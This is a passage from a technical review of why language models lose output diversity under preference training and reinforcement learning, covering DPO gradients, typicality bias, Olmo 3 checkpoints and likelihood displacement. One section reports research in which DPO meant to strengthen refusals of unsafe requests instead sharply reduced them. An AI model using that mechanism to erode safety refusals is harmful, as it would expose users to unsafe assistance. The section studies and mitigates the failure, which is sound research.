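In their experiment with equal rewards, the model's answers became less varied than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. Across a range of $\beta$ values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely from the start. The optimum would have kept both answers in their original ratio, so some of the collapse probably came from how training proceeded.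 An answer that turns up more often gets more updates in its favour, and a weak penalty does little to reverse this.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, also distinguish the optimum of the objective from the effects of optimisation along the way. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both regions for every positive $\beta$, while self-distillation kept only one. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct response and supplies the training signal for the other responses. Common solutions are more likely to serve as the example, and the copy favours responses that resemble the example. They also show that even the optimum of self-distillation can widen the gap between two equally correct responses.

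Other explanations focus on different terms of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards similar responses to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as only working against that pressure. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point to the penalty's standard direction, reverse KL, which measures the policy's divergence from the reference model and averages over the policy's own responses, whereas forward KL averages over the reference model's responses. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the optimum can be broad or narrow under either direction, and that the penalty's strength and the size of the reward gaps matter more than the direction.

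Most of these experiments used automatic checks, but GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chatbot conversations with a reward model. After GRPO, semantic variety on a separate set of creative prompts fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of functionally different responses hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. The learned reward therefore made responses somewhat closer in meaning, a far smaller effect than the collapse to a single integer.

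### The preference for familiar text

With human preferences, two responses of equal quality may still get different rewards. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. In *Verbalized Sampling*, which also proposes a prompting remedy, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting pattern in preference data typicality bias. They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the reward as

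$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A positive $\alpha$ raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, as sampling at a lower temperature does. This matters most when many responses are equally good. Suppose A, B and C all have the same true reward. Without the bias, they keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, so A, which was already the most common response, becomes more common even though it is no better than the others.

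Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

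They also ran five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base model gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. This evidence is weaker because it doesn't adjust for quality, and a good response may be more probable because it is good. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the four datasets, so human readers' psychology can't be the direct cause of the result there.

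The HelpSteer result is harder to explain away, though two responses with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may find the clearer one more probable. The estimates of $\alpha$ are also on a different scale from the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. For a response of 200 tokens, the weight on the whole response is 0.57/200, and the exponent is about 1.03. This much smaller exponent still favours a typical response. If its tokens are likelier by 0.1 nats on average, its odds against an equally useful rival of the same length grow by a factor of about 1.8. The data support a bias towards familiar text, but they do not show how much of the sameness in trained models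 it causes.

### The stages of Olmo 3

The most detailed record of where variety disappears comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at every stage of its training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines of training that descend from it:

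- The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its fine-tuning data were about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and went through another round of fine-tuning, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. It then had DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
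- The six RL-Zero models had reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without fine-tuning or DPO. They differ in the kind of task rewarded and, in two cases, in having trained for longer.

The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested opinions. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, and compared only the final answers, leaving out the written-out reasoning. Preference training usually samples at a higher temperature, so the differences between stages are more informative than the absolute levels. Their main measure was the average cosine distance between sentence embeddings, which is zero when all responses have the same embedding. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

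| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score for a set of 16 responses fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ended at 1.3. On story prompts it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language-model judge rated the finished models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Wording often became more varied over the same training stages. On the story prompts, the Think line's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

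Karouzos and colleagues link the large early loss in the Think line to its two teachers. Fine-tuning fits a model to its examples, and two related teachers supply a limited range of examples. The Instruct line supports this more strongly than the table suggests. It started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and the second round of fine-tuning reduced that loss to 38%. Broader data, or more training on different data, can therefore restore some variety.

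DPO then removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line, which had little left. The effect of a preference stage thus depends on the starting model, which may be why DPO looked so different in the Zephyr and Tulu 3 comparisons. But the two lines ended with nearly the same amount of variety. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning data affect when and how abruptly variety disappears, but not how much remains at the end. They did not deliberately vary the breadth of the data, so the link to the data is a correlation across two lines that also differ in other ways.

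RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety, but its models solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. How much variety remained also depended on the reward. The model rewarded for following format instructions kept 99%, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed little variety on average, but on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's variety.

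Always reasoning in the same format could also make a model's answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks, but variety did not recover. The largest gain was in story writing, where semantic variety rose by 0.046, a small part of what training had removed.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

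A base model's responses may vary because many of them are wrong in different ways, and losing that variety is an improvement. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. The loss of variety that remains among correct responses is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

The share of the loss that was real narrowing varied widely across tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and less than 10% on another (HumanEval). Sentence embeddings may miss differences in how programs work, so the figures for code are the least certain.

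On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 responses were correct, compared with about 15 for the Think model. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different responses, was 1.7 among the base model's correct responses, so even these amounted to fewer than two different ones. For the finished models, it was between 1.3 and 1.6 on most tasks. The score tends to rise with the number of responses, so this comparison probably understates how much the variety fell.

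This loss of diversity makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the Think model's accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4%, compared with 24% for the base model. On TruthfulQA, every model's majority answer was less accurate than its single answer, because the models converged on popular misconceptions.

### Patterns already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness is already latent in the base model, which stage comparisons treat as the varied starting point, and that later training reveals and strengthens it. They first tested four models from the Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 families, drawing 50 responses to each of the 100 open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues had used. After fine-tuning, responses to most prompts already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning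 raised it only a little, and the prompts with the most uniform responses stayed largely the same. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a cosine of 0.7 is weak evidence of a shared idea, but the later changes are small regardless of that threshold.

Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested or used the images they expected to see. The fine-tuned model still had a dominant image for four of the topics, such as a river for time. Because the fine-tuning data had not supplied these images, they must have come from pretraining.

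Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the responses, compared with 1% to 12% for the sixth most common image. The model did not pick up an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, at all. But in their own results, five to seven copies of the food metaphor for time were enough for the model to learn it, which contradicts their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. The experiment does show that a familiar pattern needs far less training data than an unfamiliar one.

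Prompting alone produced a similar collapse. The Llama base model's images ranged from rubber bands to worms when the prompt introduced a metaphor about time without further context. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might, 87% of the model's metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of the Olmo 3 base model's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3's compared time to a thief. Other topics were less uniform. For example, the most common image for nostalgia appeared in 16% to 31% of metaphors.

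These results complicate comparisons between base and finished models. The finished model may seem less varied partly because it always writes as an assistant, while the base model continues all sorts of text. But the dominant image sometimes changed during training, so a base model seems to contain several possible patterns, and training affects which one prevails. The study covers only metaphors on five topics, and its fine-tuning experiments used only one model. Recent pretraining data may also include text from earlier assistants, so some of these patterns may themselves come from preference training.

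### Fewer branches in the reasoning

Reinforcement learning only slightly changed the variety of final answers in the Think line of Olmo 3, but the steps that lead to an answer can still become less varied. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A language model split the solutions into steps and merged steps with the same meaning, producing a tree of possible solutions for each problem. At each branch, the researchers could measure how evenly a model divided its probability between two continuations.

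One study compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards against distilled models, which had only been fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions. In all four model families, the reinforcement-learning models chose less evenly among continuations that differed in meaning. In three families, evenness fell more for these continuations than for rewordings, although in one of the three the difference could be due to chance. So the training narrowed the choice of approach as well as the style.

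Saha and colleagues drew 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and confirmed that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different next steps in the two model families where it had started from the distilled model itself. The average fell by 2.3 for Qwen3-8B and by 8.0 for Gemma-3-12B.

The same training also made the models better at avoiding and correcting mistakes. In maze experiments, the distilled Qwen3-8B reached the goal 7.6% of the time, and the model with added reinforcement learning reached it 13.0% of the time. When the researchers blocked moves into walls, the distilled model's success rate rose to 62.6% and the other model's to 39.2%. The distilled model had failed mainly by making illegal moves, and once these were blocked, its wider choice of routes became an advantage. Yet the reinforcement-trained model was much more likely to turn back from a dead end,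 with an average probability of 15%, compared with less than 1% for the distilled model. Mazes and competition problems have definite right answers, and the study provides no evidence about rewards based on preferences.

### Models that are too varied

Judging a model too uniform requires a standard for how varied it should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses people as that standard. It divides the chance that two of a model's responses match by the chance that two people's responses match. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

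Four small instruction-tuned models answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as a member of a given demographic group. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. On programming problems, where the ratios were based on similarity of program structure instead of exact matches, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote more uniform programs than people did, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

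Fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a ratio further from 1, as when Qwen3.5-2B's rose to 2.22 on one survey early in fine-tuning.

The direction of the error depends on the starting model as well as on the data. If $p$ is the target distribution over next tokens, $q$ is the fitted one, and $C$ is the chance that two draws coincide, then

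$$\mathbb E[C(q)]-C(p)=\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q)+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b$$

where the average is over repeated fits, $\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q)$ is the total variance between them, and $b$ is the difference between the average fit and the target. The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards sameness. The third can be negative. Suppose the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but every fit gives 0.5 to each. The three terms are 0, 0.32 and −0.64, and the model is too varied by 0.32.

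Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. The bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1 nat, which is easy to exceed over a long response. But it implies that fine-tuning on enough data from a varied source need not narrow a model, which fits the recovery in the Instruct line of Olmo 3. Preference training does not train the model to match such a source. More preference data can bring the policy closer to the optimum for its rewards, but if that optimum puts 92% of the probability on one response, a better-trained policy will repeat that response more often.

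## What a preference pair teaches when its two responses are alike

A model that keeps giving nearly the same response produces preference pairs whose two responses are nearly identical. DPO can fail on such a pair in three ways. The gradient can be too small to matter, the label can be little better than random, and the update can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. The experiments on these problems used preference labels from people, reward models or language-model judges, so they apply more directly to preference training than results from verifiable rewards do.

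### The gradient of one pair

The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$ with $z=\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $h(y)$ is just the score gradient, $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\,\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]$$

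The factor in front of the last bracket is a single number for the whole pair. It is $\beta/2$ when training starts and shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen response. The bracket gives the direction of the update, which depends only on the difference between the two score gradients.

If the two responses are identical, the bracket is zero and the pair contributes no gradient, although its loss stays at $\log 2$ throughout training. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports one such pair in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where the chosen and rejected responses were both the single word "Female."

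### A pair that differs in one word

A response's score gradient is a sum with one term per token:

$$s(y)=\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Each term depends on the token and on everything before it. Suppose the chosen response is "Hang a large mirror opposite the window", the rejected one is "Hang a small mirror opposite the window", and each word is one token. The terms for "Hang" and "a" are the same in both sums, so they cancel exactly, as do the terms for any shared opening.

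At the third word, the two responses still share the same context but have different tokens. Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so the denominator cancels and $\log p(\text{large})-\log p(\text{small})$ equals the difference between the two tokens' scores. The update raises the score of "large", lowers the score of "small" by the same amount, and has no direct effect on any other token's score.

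From the fourth word on, the two responses use the same tokens again, but in different contexts. Suppose the policy gives "mirror" a probability of 0.6 after "Hang a large" and 0.5 after "Hang a small". The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, so the chosen response pushes the score of "mirror" up by 0.4 after "Hang a large", and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.5 after "Hang a small". A network represents these two contexts almost identically, so most of the push cancels in the shared parameters, leaving a slight push against "mirror".

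Tokens the policy already expects add little to the gradient. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that the total size of a token's gradient with respect to all the scores is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is close to zero for a confident prediction. If "window" has a probability of 0.99 in both contexts, it adds almost nothing. *ConfPO* (2025) measured token gradients in Llama-3-8B and found a long-tailed distribution, with a few tokens' gradients far larger than the rest. When two responses differ by one word, that word is likely to provide most of the training signal.

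Because of that concentration, DPO keeps updating on a nearly identical pair long after the policy has learned which word to prefer. With $\beta=0.1$, the pair's weight falls from $0.5\beta$ to $0.1\beta$ only once the gap $h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ reaches $\ln 9/0.1$, about 22 nats. Two responses that differ at 200 positions can reach this gap with 0.11 nats per position. If the later words contribute nothing, the one-word pair must get the whole gap from a single choice, so the odds of "large" against "small" must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

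### Small gradients and preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, try to identify prompts with weak gradients before training. For two responses sampled from the policy, let $p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)=\sigma(\beta[h(y_i)-h(y_j)])$ be the probability, implied by the policy, that the first beats the second. The preference variance of a prompt is the variance of this probability over random pairs:

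$$\text{PVar}_\theta[x]=\operatorname{Var}_{y_i,y_j}\big[p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)\big]$$

It is zero if every comparison is a toss-up and can't exceed 0.25. Their theorem states that

$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(x)\|\le C\cdot\text{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

where $C$ grows with $\beta$, the maximum response length and the sensitivity of the model's scores to its parameters. The proof splits the pairs at a threshold $c$. Pairs whose probability is within $c$ of one half contribute at most a multiple of $c$. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of the remaining pairs to $\text{PVar}/c^2$. Choosing $c$ to minimise the sum of the two parts gives the cube root.

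At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implied probability is exactly one half and the variance is zero. The bound then implies that the gradient is zero, but the weight on a labelled pair is $\beta/2$, and DPO does learn from it. The bound can hold here only if the average is over pairs whose order carries no information.

In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate the variance with a separate reward model. If four of five responses have the same reward and the fifth scores one point more, the estimate is 0.021. A second theorem covers this version by adding an error term inside the cube root, which includes twice the largest disagreement between the policy's implied reward and the reward model's. A disagreement of half a point adds 1, which is four times the largest possible variance. The theorems motivate the method, but the evidence for it comes from the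 experiments.

The experiments compared the half of the prompts with the highest variance against a random half and the half with the lowest variance. They used the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model and the win rate is adjusted for response length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback scored 36.2% for the top half, 34.9% for the random half and 34.8% for the bottom half. The gaps were widest for Mistral-7B on prompts from Chatbot Arena, at 32.5%, 29.1% and 28.2%.

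In another run, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset and 24.8% before DPO. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but according to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the preferred responses.

The gains from selecting prompts by preference variance are modest but consistent in direction across models and datasets. They do not isolate the effect of near-duplicates, because preference variance is also low when a prompt's responses are quite different but equally good. Selecting by variance also tends to select larger reward gaps, because the models trained on each half of the data used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. On another dataset, selecting by variance did better than selecting by the largest reward gap, but with the 8-billion-parameter reward model the length-controlled results differed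 only slightly, at 35.1% against 34.7%.

### Labels on nearly equal responses

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that the better response wins only 52.5% of comparisons. Let $q$ be the true probability that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$. Averaged over possible labels, the DPO update is proportional to

$$\beta\,\big(q-\sigma(\beta[h(y_1)-h(y_2)])\big)\,\big[s(y_1)-s(y_2)\big]$$

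At the start of training, the factor before the last bracket is $\beta(q-0.5)$, here $0.025\beta$. This is an average over labels. For any single label the factor is either $0.5\beta$ or $-0.5\beta$, twenty times the average in size, so it would take about 400 independent labels for the average to be as large as its standard error.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same principle for a response compared with many others. The response's probability rises if its true win rate is higher than the rate implied by the policy, and falls if it is lower. The result treats each response separately, so it leaves out how updating one response affects similar ones.

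A wrong label does less harm when the two responses have nearly equal score gradients, because the update is then small. An arbitrary label does more harm when the responses are clearly different but equally good, such as one that suggests a mirror for a small kitchen and one that suggests open shelves, because the update is then full-sized.

### When the chosen response loses probability too

DPO rewards a wider gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss decreases. The lost probability goes to other responses, which is harmless if they are as good as the chosen one, but they can also mean the opposite of it.

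A first-order calculation shows when it happens. A small step against the gradient of one pair changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|s(y_w)\|^2-s(y_w)\cdot s(y_l)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto s(y_w)\cdot s(y_l)-\|s(y_l)\|^2$$

The chosen response loses probability if the inner product of the two responses' score gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For near-duplicates, the inner product and the squared length are almost equal, so a slight difference in length between the gradients can decide whether the chosen response gains or loses probability.

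As DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response's tokens, the factor $1-p$ grows, which can make that response's gradient longer. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute DPO's failure to raise the probability of chosen responses to the dominance of rejected ones, and propose bounding the rejected responses' influence. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives the example of a chosen response with probability 0.10 and a rejected one with probability 0.02, for which the gradient on the rejected response is five times as strong. That ratio is for derivatives with respect to the probabilities. In the parameter gradient, the two score gradients have equal coefficients, so any imbalance comes from their lengths.

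Razin and colleagues produced displacement in a very simple setting. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to answer with the preferred word, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
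|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

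The preferred word lost probability whether the rejected word meant nearly the same thing or the opposite. When the two meant nearly the same, words of opposite meaning became more likely, but when they were opposites, the increase went to the preferred word written with different spacing or capitals.

The geometry of the last layer explains this. The network turns the context into a vector called the hidden embedding. It scores each token by taking the inner product of the hidden embedding with the token's own vector, its unembedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. If those unembeddings are similar, their difference can leave out most of what they share and point in another direction.

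Suppose the unembeddings are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", with the first coordinate standing roughly for negation. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.135, 0.001 and 0.864. The step widens the margin between "No" and "Never", as the loss is designed to do, but it also makes "Yes" the most likely response.

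### The CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training can move each of these embeddings freely, and find that displacement grows with the inner products between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The exact expression has coefficients between −2 and 2, most of them positive in practice. Setting them all to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If $V_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen response and $V_l$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

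$$\text{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=V_w\cdot V_l-\|V_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the first-order condition above, but it uses summed embeddings instead of score gradients and reverses the sign, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs within each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's CHES score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception for any model tested, while at the low end chosen responses gained probability.

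They repeated the test with subsets ranked by edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign. The chosen responses became more likely in almost all of these subsets, and the few decreases were small. Ranking by the inner product of the final hidden embeddings alone did no better.

The formulas suggest two reasons why edit distance fails, though Razin and colleagues offer no separate explanation. Edit distance counts changed tokens, not how the model represents them, so two refusals in quite different words have a large edit distance even if their hidden embeddings nearly coincide. It also stays the same when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, while CHES, like the gradient condition, depends on which response training pushes down.

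Length explains part of this asymmetry. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a chosen response of $m$ tokens and a rejected one of $n$ tokens would have a CHES of $m(n-m)$. For a chosen response of 100 tokens, that is 2,000 if the rejected one has 120 tokens and −2,000 if it has 80. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response did tend to be longer than the chosen one. Neither of the two alternative measures was the difference in length, so length may account for some of the advantage of CHES in this test.

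### Refusals that taught compliance

In the most serious case, models were trained on pairs of their own responses. Razin and colleagues wanted to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They sampled two responses per request and preferred refusals to compliance, using a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the requests both responses were refusals.

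DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops were similar on requests held out from training. Refusals fell even though the training was meant only to increase them and nothing in it rewarded helpfulness.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two different kinds of compliance both tended to have high scores, and training on either type alone reproduced the drop.

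These models are small and date from 2024, and the setting is deliberately unfavourable. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO usually improves models despite it. Displacement is most dangerous when the probability lost by the chosen response can move to a much worse response, for example from a refusal to compliance.

### Interference between pairs

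Similar responses can also interfere when they belong to different pairs. A dataset may contain a response that is chosen in one pair and a near-duplicate that is rejected in another. Training then pushes the probability of one up and the other down, and the two effects largely cancel.

Kim and colleagues found that a single gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and hardly changed unrelated responses. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to similar responses affecting one another. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not separate the effect of similarity from the other things that change when many pairs share one update.

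### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Some remedies keep the similar pairs and change the loss. Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's term $h(y_l)$ by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. To first order, and with the pair's weight held fixed, the change in the chosen response's log-probability becomes proportional to $\|s(y_w)\|^2-f\,s(y_w)\cdot s(y_l)$. That log-probability therefore rises more, or falls less, than under plain DPO whenever the inner product is positive, which it was for 71.4% of test pairs in UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The margin between the responses is usually smaller than under plain DPO.

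With $f=0.95$, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 after plain DPO (lower means the model finds the text more predictable). Setting $f$ to 1.05 soon produced unreadable output. The effect on quality was less clear. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, seven of the sixteen settings beat plain DPO for Llama-3-8B, and three of sixteen did for Qwen2-7B. Restoring the chosen response's probability is evidently not enough by itself to improve a model.

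GAW-PO works token by token. Dutulescu and colleagues compare the gradient of each rejected token with that of the chosen response and with an average over all chosen responses. They take the larger inner product, $a_t$, and multiply the token's term in the loss by

$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{a_t}{\max_{t'}|a_{t'}|}\right)$$

A rejected solution may contain correct arithmetic up to its one mistake, and GAW-PO penalizes that arithmetic less than the mistake. On Olmo 3's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, GAW-PO beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points over eleven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. DPO deteriorated sharply as $\beta$ was lowered, while GAW-PO kept improving. Its token weights can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and a token whose gradient is unrelated gets 0.5. The method therefore roughly halves the total penalty as well as redistributing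 it, and some of the gain may come from the halving.

### Dissimilar pairs in REAL

Another approach is to avoid similar pairs. In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) selected pairs before labelling, using the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings. They took Reddit posts with three replies each and built one training set from the two most similar replies to each post, one from the two least similar and one from random pairs. A fourth set used the replies nearest the centres of two clusters, which with three replies amounts to a mixture of the least similar and random pairs.

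They trained three small models on each set and measured the average difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs. For Llama-2-7B, the difference was 2.85 after training on the most similar pairs, 3.18 on random pairs, 3.28 on the least similar pairs and 3.65 on the cluster centres. The sets ranked in the same order for the other two models.

In a second experiment, they split Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has one pair of responses per prompt, into halves by how similar the two responses in each pair were. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

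| Training pairs | Harmlessness: Phi-1.5, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness: Phi-1.5, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More similar half | 0.53, 0.65, 0.66 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.78 |
| Random half | 0.54, 0.64, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.76 |
| Less similar half | 0.55, 0.69, 0.72 | 0.76, 0.72, 0.80 |

The less similar half did best in all six columns. But each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of 0.042 to 0.045. That implies a 90% margin of error of about 0.07, which is larger than any gap in the table (at most 0.06) and about ten times the 0.0074 that Zhang and colleagues report. The more similar half also beat the random half in three of the six columns, so the evidence that similar pairs do harm is weaker than the evidence in favour of dissimilar ones.

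Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to label errors. When GPT-4 relabelled 200 pairs from each group, it agreed with the original labels least often on the similar pairs. They also cite the Llama 3 report as a precedent for filtering out similar samples after pretraining, but note that the report gives no technical details or rigorous analysis of this filtering. Their description doesn't make clear whether the problem was similar wording or similar quality.

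### Close in form, far apart in reward

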